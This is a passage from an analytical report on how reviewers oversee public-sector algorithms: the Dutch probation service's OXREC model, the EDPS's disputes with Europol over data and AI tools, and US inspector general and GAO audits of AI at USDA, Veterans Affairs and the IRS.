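The service replied that OXREC did not ask about ethnicity. A member of parliament asked Dekker, the minister for legal protection, whether anyone had tested the model for indirect profiling. Dekker (2020) answered that the neighbourhood score selected people by their social and economic position, not by ethnicity. The inspectorate, which is part of the same ministry, pointed out in its report that neither reply explained why the score could not select by both.

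The service also argued that the neighbourhood score hardly mattered, because it changed the result by only 0 to 2% on average. The inspectors used this as an argument against the score. The human rights institute's standards allow an agency to use a likely stand-in for ethnicity only under strict conditions, one of which is that it substantially improves the model, and a characteristic with almost no effect is unlikely to do that. The effect of removing income, the other likely stand-in, was unknown.

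The service had taken no steps since 2020 to prevent, measure or reduce possible discrimination. It had never written the data protection impact assessment that the law required for this kind of profiling, and its assessment for its advisory work as a whole didn't mention algorithms. The probation director, Jessica Westerik, told Dutch television that the service had taken the warning "very seriously" but had enough scientific evidence to consider neighbourhood and income relevant (Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026)). That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a characteristic can predict reoffending and still put an ethnic group at an unfair disadvantage.

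The inspectors showed that the service had not justified its use of the two characteristics. They did not measure whether OXREC treated ethnic groups differently, although the Swedish inspectorate had tested the parental benefit model for such differences.

### Is OXREC artificial intelligence?

The service and the inspectorate also disagreed about whether the EU AI Act covers OXREC. The service thought it did not, because OXREC doesn't keep learning while in use, so the service had made no preparations. The inspectorate replied, correctly, that the Act does not require a system to keep learning. Under the Act's definition, an AI system must "infer" from its input how to produce an output such as a prediction. The inspectorate concluded that OXREC does this, because a computer worked out its parameters from data on prisoners who had or had not reoffended. It classed OXREC as a high-risk AI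 system, which will have to meet most of the Act's requirements from August 2030. It excluded the three models for sex offenders because people had devised their scoring rules.

In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) think this is too certain. OXREC's parameters come from Cox regression, a statistical method developed in the 1970s to estimate patients' chances of survival. The researchers chose the characteristics and the structure of the model, and the computer only calculated the weight of each characteristic. A neural network can also find combinations of characteristics that nobody specified, such as a separate risk group of young people with many convictions. A court could therefore decide that real inference requires more than OXREC does.

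But they do not conclude that OXREC falls outside the Act. They find the inspectorate's reasoning persuasive at first sight and note that experts routinely call some equally simple methods machine learning. They also doubt the inspectorate's distinction between OXREC and the other three models, which are also based on statistical research. A broad definition could bring much everyday statistics in medicine, banking and education under the Act, while a narrow one could exclude software that affects whether people go to prison. The EU's Court of Justice will have to decide.

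The answer determines which duties the service will have under the Act. It does not change the coding faults or the missing impact assessment, so the service could not have defended itself by winning this argument.

### Seven months between warning and pause

The inspectorate told the boards of the three probation organisations about its first findings in July 2025 and pointed out the risks of using OXREC. The ministry also knew by mid-2025, according to Struijs and Van Bruggen's *Vragen van het lid Struijs* (2026). The boards began work on impact assessments, software repairs and better management of their algorithms, and asked the ministry to pay for this work.

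The service corrected the swapped formulas in the autumn. The inspectorate delivered its final report in December and published it on 12 February 2026, and the service paused OXREC the same day. At the usual rate, officers would have used it roughly 25,000 more times between the warning and the pause.

Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) attributes the delay to careful preparation, because the pause changed the daily work of many officers, who would now rely on their own structured assessment and have a colleague check the result. The service also needed to agree the change with prosecutors, courts and the prison service. This explains some delay, but arranging for a second officer to read a report does not obviously take seven months. The service also kept using OXREC while the worst fault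 was active and stopped only after repairing it. If the size of the technical error had determined the timing, the service would have paused OXREC in July.

### Why the service stopped without an order

The report's recommendations were not binding, and the inspectors were cautious even about recommending a pause. They called it "logical" to repair the faults as soon as possible and to suspend OXREC if that couldn't happen soon. But they added that they had not studied the consequences, and that the service expected a suspension to cause serious operational problems. The press text said more bluntly that the service must fix the faults quickly or temporarily stop using OXREC.

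The ministry says the service decided on the pause because of the report's critical conclusions and its own discussions with the inspectors. Sweden's benefits agency, in contrast, gave other reasons when it withdrew its model.

The evidence was also hard to dispute because it showed that the Dutch service's software used the wrong formula, whereas the Swedish agency could question whether an inspectorate had chosen a proper measure of fairness. The Dutch inspectorate published the service's objections and its own replies, so outsiders could judge any remaining disagreements.

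The publication date of the inspectors' report probably determined when the probation service stopped using the algorithm. A week before publication, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's internal memo *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) warned that the findings would attract political attention, because probation advice influences decisions such as whether to hold a suspect before trial. The first parliamentary questions arrived the day after publication, and the state secretary could answer that the service had already stopped using it.

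The probation service had a further reason to pause OXREC, because its reports went to judges and prosecutors, and a defence lawyer who had read the inspectorate's findings could challenge any report that cited a score. The ministry hints at this in its letter when it says that officers should not have to justify using the tool. Pausing OXREC was also fairly easy, unlike ending Robodebt, since officers could still give advice without it.

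Dutch government bodies do not always stop using an algorithm after a respected reviewer criticises it. In December 2026 the benefits office was still using one that the Court of Audit had criticised in May 2025, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026). The algorithm finds parents who may need help to avoid large repayments, and stopping it would leave some of them without an offer of help.

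### The plan to bring it back

The service intends to use OXREC again after a full check of the software and a study of possible discrimination. It will remove the neighbourhood and income questions only if it finds that they lead to unjustified differences in treatment. The service imposed the pause itself, so it can also lift it.

The inspectorate had asked for a progress report every six months, and the government promised parliament an update in the autumn of 2026. By early December there was no public sign that OXREC was back in use. The *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* entry in the government's Algorithm Register lists the model as "in use", but the service last changed the entry in December 2025, two months before the pause.

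## Europol and the deletion order that legislators overrode

The Dutch probation service paused OXREC on advice it could legally have declined. Europol, the EU's police agency, by contrast, received a binding order in January 2022 to erase data on people it had not linked to crime. Before the main deadline, EU legislators changed the law so that Europol could keep data it would otherwise have had to erase.

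Europol, based in The Hague, collects data from national police forces, analyses them and passes the results back. It makes no arrests. Its reviewer is the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's institutions and agencies. The Supervisor advises on new laws, inspects agencies, and can admonish them or order them to erase data. It also enforces the EU AI Act against EU bodies. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, pass the laws that the Supervisor enforces and jointly appoint the head of the office, a post Wojciech Wiewiórowski has held since 2019.

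### The data Europol could not sort

Under its 2016 regulation, Europol could use personal data for certain kinds of analysis only if it had put each person into a category, such as suspect, convicted offender, witness, victim or contact of a suspect. This rule works for a file that names five suspects but works badly for a copy of a seized server, which may hold messages from thousands of people whom nobody suspects of anything. Europol has to analyse the copy to categorise the people in it, but on a strict reading of the regulation it could not analyse the data until it had categorised them.

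The Supervisor opened an inquiry on its own initiative and admonished Europol on 17 September 2020 (Campos Sánchez-Bordona, 2025, *Opinion of Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona delivered on 8 May 2025*). Europol responded with an action plan under which it would keep storing uncategorised datasets. On 3 January 2022, the Supervisor decided that the plan did not fix the breach and gave Europol six months from receipt to categorise the people in any new dataset, and 12 months to do the same for the data it already held. Europol had to erase whatever it had not categorised by those deadlines.

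The regulation set no storage period for this purpose, so the Supervisor derived a six-month limit by analogy with a neighbouring provision, and said so in its decision. This was reasonable, since the alternative was to let Europol keep the data indefinitely. But it also made the order easier to override, because the legislators could present a new law as a clarification.

### The legislators respond

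Parliament and the Council were already negotiating a wider reform of Europol's powers. On 19 January 2022, 16 days after the order, many national delegations in the Council welcomed a proposal for a new article on the data Europol already held. A Council document written five days later, which Campos Sánchez-Bordona quotes, explicitly linked the article to the Supervisor's decision, which according to the document "confirms the need for a rapid adoption of the regulation". France, which held the Council's presidency, prepared the legal solution, according to Agence Europe's *Retroactive data processing*. Member states considered the data crucial for fighting crime and for their investigations.

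Parliament and the Council adopted the law on 8 June, and it took effect on 28 June. Two transitional articles, 74a and 74b, gave Europol a new period to categorise the datasets it already held. They also let member states retroactively authorise Europol to process large datasets the states had sent, as eucrim's *General Court* explains. This could include data on people outside every permitted category, if the data supported an ongoing criminal investigation.

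The new law came about halfway through Europol's 12 months for the old data, which would have ended in early January 2023. In July 2022 the Supervisor asked Europol whether it was still carrying out the order. Europol replied on 22 August that it was following certain points, but could not yet say what the position would be in January or whether it would send more progress reports. By then it had deleted some of the data, so the order had some effect.

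#### Whether the legislators had a point

Parliament argued that it had simply used its legitimate power to amend the law. That is hard to fault in principle, because a data protection authority applies the rules that elected legislators make, and the legislators may decide that the rules are too strict for police work. The European legislators also acted openly. They changed the text of the law, so anyone could read what they had done and object. The Australian government, by contrast, went ahead with Robodebt without new legislation, although its lawyers had told it that legislation was needed.

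The Supervisor mainly objected that the change applied to data Europol already held. The Star's *Europol data practices target of EU privacy watchdog lawsuit* (2022) reported that it went to court so that legislators could not "unduly 'move the goalposts'". An agency has less reason to obey the law if it expects legislators to legalise a breach once a reviewer finds it.

The Supervisor also warned of "anticipatory obedience", in which a reviewer softens its decisions to avoid provoking the legislators. For example, a supervisor who expected a 12-month deadline to lead to a new law might set a three-year deadline instead, and nobody outside the office would know why. The danger is plausible, though the Supervisor's lawsuit is evidence that the office had not yet become timid.

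The legislators could have relaxed the rule for future data and left the old data under the order. Police forces would then have had until January 2023 to sort it. But some investigations might have lost irreplaceable evidence, and Articles 74a and 74b did attach conditions to the continued use of the data. The people who lost most had no link to crime, and Europol would otherwise have had to erase their data. Few of them can have known that Europol had it, so they could not argue their case while the law was being passed.

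The episode resembles the exemption that legislators gave the Tennessee Valley Authority's dam. Europol's position was stronger in one respect, because the governments that sent it the data sat in the Council and had their own reasons for wanting to keep it.

### Four years arguing over the right to sue

On 16 September 2022 the Supervisor asked the EU's courts to annul the two articles. The courts spent the next four years on whether it was allowed to ask. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sorts those who want to challenge an EU law into three groups:

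| Who is suing | What it must show |
|---|---|
| A member state, Parliament, the Council or the Commission | No interest of its own |
| The Court of Auditors, the European Central Bank or the Committee of the Regions | That it is protecting its own prerogatives |
| Anyone else | That the law concerns it directly and individually |

The EU's auditor can therefore go to court to defend its position, but the EU's data protection authority can do so only if it meets the same conditions as a company or a private citizen.

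The Supervisor was not on the list, but it cited a precedent for suing anyway. In 1990 the Court of Justice had let Parliament sue to protect its prerogatives, although the treaty then gave it no such right. The Supervisor argued that it faced the same gap, because the conditions for applicants not on the list are so strict that a reviewer can hardly ever meet them.

The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, dismissed the case on 6 September 2023. It reasoned that Parliament had needed the 1990 exception because it had no other remedy, whereas the Supervisor could sue as an ordinary legal person if it met the conditions. The court then held that the Supervisor did not meet them. *Press Release No 134/23* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, sets out the reasons. The new law had changed the rules that the Supervisor enforced, but not the Supervisor's powers. An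 administrative decision could not restrict what legislators may enact, so the Supervisor could not rely on the law having overridden its order. The articles also left Europol some discretion, so they did not affect the Supervisor automatically.

The disagreement is over whether a reviewer's legal position consists only of its powers or also includes the force of decisions it has already taken. The Supervisor kept its powers, since it could still issue orders under the amended law, but it had lost a good deal if past decisions count too.

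The Council also objected on practical grounds that if the Supervisor won, it might be able to challenge any data protection law, which would make such laws hard to amend. The Commission feared that every other EU agency would claim the same right. The Supervisor replied that it wanted only to defend its independence, in very specific circumstances. That limit might have worked, since legislators seldom respond to a particular order by rewriting the law within months.

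Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona advised the Court of Justice on the appeal in an independent opinion, which the judges were free to reject. He agreed that the Supervisor had no special right to sue, but concluded that it met the ordinary conditions for suing. According to Riehle (2025), in *AG*, he thought the Supervisor had shown convincingly how the articles could affect its legal status, and that courts should interpret the right to sue less strictly for a body with its task. He recommended sending the case back to the General Court for a decision on the law itself.

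On 17 November 2026 the Court of Justice rejected the appeal in case C-698/23 P, holding that the 2022 law did not directly concern the Supervisor's own legal position. According to Baldari (2026) in *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati*, the judges stressed that the Supervisor is not a constitutional body and has a limited mandate. Alexandersson (2026) points out in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös* that the judges did not decide whether the law was valid or whether Europol's continued use of the data respected fundamental rights.

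It is hard to see who will now bring that question to court. The member states, Parliament, the Council and the Commission could sue without showing that the law affected them, but only within two months of its publication, and most of them had wanted the law. Someone whose data Europol kept might raise the question in their own case, if they learned that Europol had the data.

The Supervisor can still inspect Europol, and Europol still has to obey its orders. Alexandersson, who writes for a Swedish digital rights site, therefore overstates the judgment's effect when he argues in his headline that it makes the Supervisor meaningless. *Case T-578/22*, a commentary listed by Utrecht University and written after the first dismissal, was more accurate in saying that the Supervisor would have to make "the best of it" with limited administrative powers.

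### Seven models for 60 million messages

During the dispute over old data, the Supervisor began a second one over Europol's plans for new data. In 2020, police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network widely used by criminals. Europol's job was mainly to pass the captured messages to the countries that needed them. It also copied them into its own systems and asked its analysts to investigate them, according to Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data*, which draws on internal documents. There were more than 60 million message exchanges, far too many for people to read.

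Europol therefore planned seven machine learning models that it would run once over the whole dataset, to cut down what its analysts had to check. Suppose that 1% of 60 million messages matter to an investigation, and that a model finds 90% of those but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest. (These rates are invented.)

| | Messages | Flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 600,000 | 540,000 |
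| Irrelevant | 59,400,000 | 1,188,000 |
| Total | 60,000,000 | 1,728,000 |

The analysts would have 97% less to read, but more than two-thirds of the flagged messages would be irrelevant, and the model would have missed 60,000 relevant ones, some of which might clear a suspect. Whether this is acceptable depends on the real error rates, and on whether the model does worse with some languages or kinds of slang.

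#### The consultation Europol didn't want

Europol's rules required it to consult the Supervisor before starting a new type of processing that posed specific risks to people's rights, but it argued that using machine learning on these messages did not qualify. The argument had some logic, since analysts were already entitled to look for suspects and would use the models only to decide where to look. Europol's analysts also thought there was minimal risk of a model wrongly implicating someone.

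The Supervisor opened the consultation anyway. Europol had to hand over internal documents, including its data protection impact assessments, and it paused development.

Ten inspectors visited Europol's headquarters in September 2021. They found almost no records from the time of development about monitoring the models' training. Everything the Supervisor had received about that work was written after it stopped and described only part of what the data and AI team had done. Europol had also not considered the risks of bias or statistical inaccuracy.

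Records written after development are a poor substitute for records kept during it, because developers make dozens of small choices, such as which messages to train on and which failed versions to discard. A team that writes up its work afterwards may forget these choices or make them look neater than they were. The Dutch inspectors could check OXREC against published formulas and a version history, but Europol's reviewers had no comparable record of how the seven models were developed. Europol's analysts may have been right that the risk was minimal, but they had no measurements to prove it.

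Europol never used the models in its operations. The Supervisor halted their development, but Europol also had no legal mandate to develop and use AI for criminal investigations until June 2022, according to Computer Weekly. Europol got that mandate in the same reform that overrode the deletion order.

### How prior consultation works

The Supervisor's deletion order came after Europol had already collected the data and national police had come to rely on them. In a prior consultation, the review happens before a system goes into use:

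1. Europol describes the planned system and writes a data protection impact assessment.
2. It submits both to the Supervisor if the plan poses enough risk. As with EncroChat, the Supervisor can open the procedure itself if Europol does not.
3. The Supervisor examines the plan and gives an opinion, which may call for changes or tests.
4. Europol revises the plan, and the Supervisor can inspect the system later.

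An agency is more likely to give way at this stage because it can add a safeguard to a plan fairly easily, and no police force loses evidence it already has. Consultation also creates documents, even at an agency that would otherwise write few. Europol complained to Computer Weekly that the procedure "requires significant time and resources before deployment". Some of that delay is intended, but delay also harms abused children when the system is meant to find them.

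### Reports of child abuse

Europol put its first AI model, EU Cares, into use in October 2023. American technology companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit. EU Cares downloads the reports that concern Europe, checks them against Europol's records and sends them to national police almost immediately. Europol's staff used to do this by hand, but the number of reports had grown too large.

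Europol recognised in its assessment that NCMEC might send incorrect data and that the software might match a report to the wrong records. Either mistake could make an innocent person look like an owner or distributor of abuse images. But the Supervisor found that Europol had "failed to fully assess the risks" of automating the work, and warned of severe consequences. In response, Europol promised to mark doubtful data as "unconfirmed", improve its alerts for anomalies, and get better at removing reports that NCMEC had withdrawn.

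By January 2025, EU Cares had sent out 780,000 referrals, and nobody has published how many were wrong. Germany's federal police, who get their reports directly from NCMEC, found that 99,375 of the 205,728 they received in 2024 (48%) were not relevant under criminal law. That is not an error rate for EU Cares, and a report can be irrelevant under German law without anyone having made a mistake. But it suggests that a system that passes on NCMEC's reports quickly will pass on many that concern no crime, so the "unconfirmed" label could matter a great deal. Europol's promises are public only because journalists obtained the Supervisor's opinion, and they do not show whether the new safeguards work.

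### Face recognition and children under 12

By May 2023 Europol was discussing NeoFace Watch, face recognition software from the Japanese company NEC. Europol already had an in-house system, which could search about a million facial images by mid-2020. When Europol submitted the new software for consultation, the Supervisor warned that it might be less accurate on children's faces and that running the old and new systems side by side could produce inconsistent results.

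Europol then excluded the data of children under 12. Because this followed the Supervisor's warning, it is the clearest case of a consultation changing one of Europol's systems. The change addressed only part of the warning, because teenagers, who are also minors, remained in the system. The exclusion also has a drawback, because Europol uses the software in a unit that deals with child sexual exploitation, where the youngest faces may belong to victims whom investigators want to identify.

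The Supervisor also asked for a six-month pilot to find an acceptable accuracy threshold and keep false matches to a minimum. Face recognition software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and the user decides how high a score counts as a match. If one comparison in 100,000 produced a false match, a search through a million images would return about ten wrong people. A stricter threshold, with one false match in ten million comparisons, would return about one wrong person in every ten searches, but the software would also miss more of the real matches, especially in blurred pictures. The right threshold depends on the pictures, so Europol cannot simply take it from the manufacturer.

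To support its choice, Europol had cited two studies by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One stated that the tests did not use images from the internet or from video surveillance, the kind Europol would search with. In a related NIST report, NEC's algorithm had an error rate of up to 38% on photographs taken in poor light. NEC answers that NIST's latest round ranked the software the most accurate in the world, and that Britain's National Physical Laboratory found no false positives in live use under typical conditions. These results can both be true, but they don't show how the software performs on Europol's own material, which the pilot was meant to test.

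Europol signed the contract in October 2024 and told Computer Weekly that only trained experts use the software. The Supervisor later inspected it and was preparing a report when the journalists asked about its findings.

#### The officer inside Europol

Since 2023 Europol has also had an internal fundamental rights officer to check its activities. The officer, Dirk Allaerts, issued an opinion on NeoFace Watch in November 2024, a month after Europol signed the contract. He acknowledged that false positives could harm people's right to a defence or a fair trial, but cleared the software and advised Europol to disclose its use in cross-border investigations. In an earlier two-page opinion on a planned tool for recognising abuse images, he dealt with bias in four lines.

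In many of his opinions, he admits that "no tools exist for the fundamental rights assessment" of AI. His advice does not bind Europol. The Supervisor's consultations were more effective because the Supervisor is outside the agency, can ask for specific tests and can use binding powers if needed.

But the Supervisor has limited capacity, and its mandate covers only data protection, one of the rights at stake when police use AI. In 2023 Europol drew up a plan for 25 possible AI models, including some to identify deepfakes and others to work out where a photograph was taken. A thorough consultation on each would be a lot of work for a small office that also supervises every other EU agency.

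Outsiders can do little to help, because Europol refuses to publish its impact assessments. It argues that the details would help criminals and that documents it shares with the Supervisor for oversight should stay confidential. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU bodies, has repeatedly questioned the vagueness of these refusals and noted that Europol had not explained how disclosure would endanger its operations.

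### The systems outside the rules

Prior consultation covers only systems that the agency submits or that the Supervisor hears about. In 2026 the news outlets Computer Weekly, Correctiv and Solomon reported that Europol had for years processed sensitive data in places that were not properly controlled.

The largest was the Computer Forensics Network, which held identity documents, phone records, financial transactions and location data, including those of people nobody suspected of a crime. Agence Europe's *Europol accused of exploiting secret databases in breach of European privacy laws* reports that former officials put its size in 2019 at about 2,000 terabytes, almost 420 times as much as Europol's official criminal databases. That implies the official databases came to less than five terabytes. The comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because raw copies of phones and hard drives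 take up far more space than typed records, and it doesn't show how many more people were in the network.

The security weaknesses are more troubling. *Europol Faces Renewed Scrutiny Over Data Protection Failures* (Oren, 2026) summarises internal documents that described poor logging of administrators' actions, weak tracking of who had opened sensitive files, and deficient password management. Without reliable logs, neither Europol nor the Supervisor can establish afterwards who looked at a person's data or whether anyone altered it.

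The journalists also described a clandestine intelligence tool that staff called the "pressure cooker". Members of the European Parliament later told the Commission in a letter that such systems appeared in some cases to have bypassed internal and external oversight, according to Computer Weekly's *MEPs urge European Commission to take action over Europol shadow IT*.

Europol rejects the allegations and says they misrepresent its working arrangements and the law it operates under. It says that it itself approached the Supervisor about whether its systems complied, and that it is introducing safeguards as it moves to a new forensic environment.

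The Supervisor also fell short. It had followed up on the problems for years, but it stopped monitoring in February 2026, while Europol still had 15 important security recommendations to carry out. Europol's planned move might explain the decision, since there is little sense in repairing a system that is about to be retired.

The members of parliament asked the Commission in their letter for independent and enforceable oversight. In July the campaign group Front-Lex asked the Supervisor to ban any Europol data processing that breaks EU law, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Complaint urges ban on ‘unlawful’ Europol processing of personal data* (2026). By early November the Supervisor had opened a fact-finding investigation. The Supervisor has not established any new violation and is examining the evidence to decide whether to take further action.

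The law may change again. On 24 June 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation that would require member states to supply data to Europol and would expand its cooperation with private companies. Bellaert (2026), in *With greater power comes no extra accountability*, objects that it would add to Europol's powers without closing the gaps in its accountability. Statewatch (2026), in *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing*, sees it as part of a wider plan to expand police use of AI. The Supervisor can advise on the proposal, but Parliament and the Council will decide the final text, and after November's judgment the Supervisor has little prospect of challenging the result in court.

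## Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office in the United States

In the United States, inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) do much of the checking of agencies' use of AI. Inspectors general work inside the departments they investigate, unlike Europol's reviewer, while the GAO works for Congress. In the first half of 2026, they published reviews of AI at the Agriculture Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Internal Revenue Service. President Donald Trump had dismissed the inspectors general of Agriculture and Veterans Affairs in January 2025.

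### How the law makes an insider independent

The Inspector General Act of 1978 places each inspector general under the "general supervision" of the department's head, but the head generally cannot stop an audit or investigation. In a few departments, such as Defense, the head can do so, but only on grounds such as national security. The inspector general can read the department's records and subpoena documents from outside companies.

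An inspector general reports to Congress twice a year on the office's work, as in the Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The report goes first to the department's head, who must send it to Congress within 30 days and may add comments but not change the text. For an especially serious problem, the inspector general can write a special report that the head must send to Congress within seven days. Inspectors general also publish most of their reviews online.

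The president can dismiss an inspector general but must notify both houses of Congress at least 30 days beforehand. Since 2022 the president has also had to give detailed reasons specific to the case. Congress cannot veto the dismissal, but the notice gives it a month to object or to find out what the inspector general was investigating.

### An auditor that works for Congress

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is part of the legislative branch. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss them. GAO can compare departments, and much of its work starts with a request from Congress. For example, two House members from the minority party asked for its review of AI at the tax service.

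GAO can also examine offices that have no inspector general, such as the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that writes the AI rules for federal departments. But when GAO surveyed federal AI requirements for *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), officials at OMB and the White House science office declined to meet its auditors, though the science office did comment in writing. GAO can sue an agency that withholds records, but its findings lead only to recommendations.

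### Missing authorizations at the Agriculture Department

Before an Agriculture Department computer system goes into use, a senior official must sign an authorization to operate. The official reviews the system's security, specifies any changes it needs and accepts the remaining risk. In May 2026 the department's inspector general reported in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* that 73 of the department's 82 operational AI uses had started without this authorization. Two of the other nine lacked some of the required documents.

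The inspectors worked remotely from July 2025 to March 2026. They compared the department's AI list with its security records, interviewed technology officials and checked the department's policies against federal rules. The most important rule is an April 2025 OMB memorandum. It defines an AI use as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to government services. Departments must put safeguards on such uses, including testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards.

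The inspectors picked eight AI uses that sounded high-impact from their descriptions and asked for the department's assessments. The technology office had not performed or documented the required reviews. The department had appointed a chief AI officer and published a strategy, a compliance plan and an annual list of AI uses. But it had missed the deadlines for updating its policies, writing one on generative AI and putting the safeguards in place. The inspectors said this was because the department had put adopting AI ahead of security and governance.

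A system without authorization may still be secure. The inspectors reported no data breach and concluded only that the department's AI "could be vulnerable". The true number of unauthorized uses may be higher than 73, because the list dates from 2024 and relies on staff to report their own projects. The inspectors could not verify that it was complete.

The technology office agreed to all four recommendations and promised to assess the impact of every AI use, review its policies, add an AI checklist to technology purchases, and set up a process for checking authorizations when AI is introduced. The checklist is an incomplete remedy, because tools that staff build themselves may never go through purchasing. As worded, the promised process covers systems that already have an authorization and new ones that need it, but not the 73 already running without one. The inspectors did not ask the department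 to suspend those 73 systems.

### Chat tools in veterans' hospitals

Veterans Affairs gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools, its own VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, for work that may involve patient information. A doctor can paste in an appointment transcript with an instruction and receive a draft note for the patient's record. The inspector general began reviewing this practice in October 2025 and published an early warning three months later.

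The warning, VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is about two pages long. The inspectors learned from interviews that the health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. An institute with three staff and the department's chief AI officer ran its health AI through an informal collaboration. They had introduced the chat tools for clinical use without coordinating with the department's National Center for Patient Safety.

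The full report followed in June as VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

| | January warning | June report |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the review began | 3 months | 8 months |
| Evidence | Interviews and policy documents | Also shared prompts, internal messages and a search of safety reports |
| Main finding | No formal way to track AI risks | Also, no safeguards like those on a similar tool |
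| Recommendations | None | Three |
| Response | Patient-safety staff join an AI committee | Guidance promised by April 2027 |

The warning had an effect even though it made no recommendations. In 2025 the patient safety centre had asked for an AI category in the system where staff report medical errors, but the military health agency that shares the system had made no formal decision. After the warning, the centre planned to include the category in the system's next update. To issue the warning quickly, the inspectors used a memo that did not meet their usual reporting standard and had thinner evidence.

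#### No incident reports and no way to find the incidents

For the full report, the inspectors searched for mentions of AI in the error-reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found none. This is poor evidence of safety, because the system had no AI category and the department could not identify which records staff had written with a chat tool. If an AI-drafted note omitted an allergy and a patient then received the wrong drug, staff would probably report a medication error without knowing that AI had contributed to it.

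The inspectors also examined an app in which staff shared their prompts. Of 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes. But the inspectors did not run the prompts to check the results for accuracy. They cited error rates from an outside study by Elham Asgari and colleagues, which found invented information in 1.5% of AI-written sentences. The researchers considered 44% of those errors major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

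If errors were spread evenly, five 30-sentence notes would contain about one major invention (30 × 0.015 × 0.44 ≈ 0.2 per note) before a doctor checked them. Checking therefore matters, but this estimate comes from a different system with different prompts, so the rate at Veterans Affairs could be higher or lower.

#### The search-engine argument

The department already had stricter rules for Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes. It classed the scribe as high-impact, which required testing before use and continued monitoring. It did not class the chat tools as high-impact, although staff used them for much the same work. The department's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed that each user was responsible for the result.

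The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine links to existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text. The leaders had a better argument in the memorandum in which OMB tells departments to remove bureaucratic obstacles to AI. Applying the scribe's full safeguards to a chat tool would also be excessive when someone uses it to rewrite an email. But the memorandum classifies AI by its use, so the department could have applied the safeguards only when the chat tool was used for clinical notes.

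The head of the health service, John Bartrum, accepted two of the three recommendations and the third "in principle". The department promised guidance covering tests before deployment, monitoring, and penalties for improper use. The target date is 15 months after the warning. The department did not suspend clinical use in the meantime, and the inspectors had not recommended that it do so. Neither tool could search the web during the review, but by publication the department had switched on web search in Copilot Chat.

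### The tax service's list and its missing staff

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) reported ten AI uses in August 2022 and had 126 by June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Seventy-seven of the 126 were still in development. Some score tax returns to help officials decide whom to audit. Others are chatbots and voice bots, which handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season. One automatically pauses a refund if the return shows signs of identity theft, and an employee then decides whether to release the money.

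GAO's auditors spent almost two years on the review. They tested the IRS's AI list for gaps and contradictions, compared it with technical documents and interviewed the officials responsible for AI. They found flaws in at least 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and almost a tenth lacked basic information such as whether the system was already running.

Some systems were missing altogether. The criminal investigation unit had left out several AI tools that gather information online to build cases against suspects. Officials there said OMB's earlier instructions had been unclear about commercial tools, and that listing some tools might have revealed sensitive information to people outside law enforcement. The IRS had also omitted the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, including through biometrics. The officials in charge of the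 contract hadn't known ID.me used AI. There could be more such cases, because the IRS had not searched thousands of its contract documents.

GAO and the IRS disagreed about what counts as one use of AI. The IRS had built a model to choose tax returns for research audits, and two other units later used it to choose returns they suspected of errors. The IRS listed these as one use because the goals were similar. GAO wanted separate entries because the risks may differ. A wrong choice in a research sample might subject a taxpayer to an unnecessary audit, but a model used to find likely errors could repeatedly single out the same kind of taxpayer.

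#### Who was left to maintain the list

The auditors traced some of the problems to staff cuts. Between January and May 2025, the IRS research unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI full- or part-time, about a tenth of its staff. Some retired or took incentives to resign, and others were dismissed because they were still on probation. The team that oversees AI lost more than three-quarters of its employees and contractors. It stopped reviewing the list for quality and accepted incomplete entries, reasoning that a partial entry was better than none.

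The cuts could also make the models worse. The IRS trains its audit-selection models on the results of past audits, so with fewer auditors it has less data to update them when tax law changes.

GAO made eight recommendations, and the IRS agreed to all of them. The first was to identify the AI skills the agency needs and plan how to fill the gaps. But the IRS was under a hiring freeze and a government-wide limit of one new employee for every four who leave. It cannot lift those restrictions itself, though it can write the plan and train existing staff.

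The IRS made some improvements before GAO published its report. In 2024 the auditors pointed out wrong dates in the list, and the IRS corrected them in time to meet an OMB deadline. In February 2026, while it had GAO's draft for comment, the IRS published a new policy that explained how to list contractors' AI and sensitive law enforcement tools. GAO then narrowed one of its recommendations to cover only the agency's internal communications.

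### What the reviewers left untested

In the three reviews, inspectors and auditors mostly checked lists, policies, authorizations and division of responsibility, as the Dutch auditors had done with nine government algorithms. None of the reviews measured whether an AI system gave the right answers. This focus fits Paul Light's conclusion about inspectors general and rule-checking. Starting with such checks is also sensible, because nobody can test a system they don't know about, and checking authorizations let a small team cover 82 uses at once.

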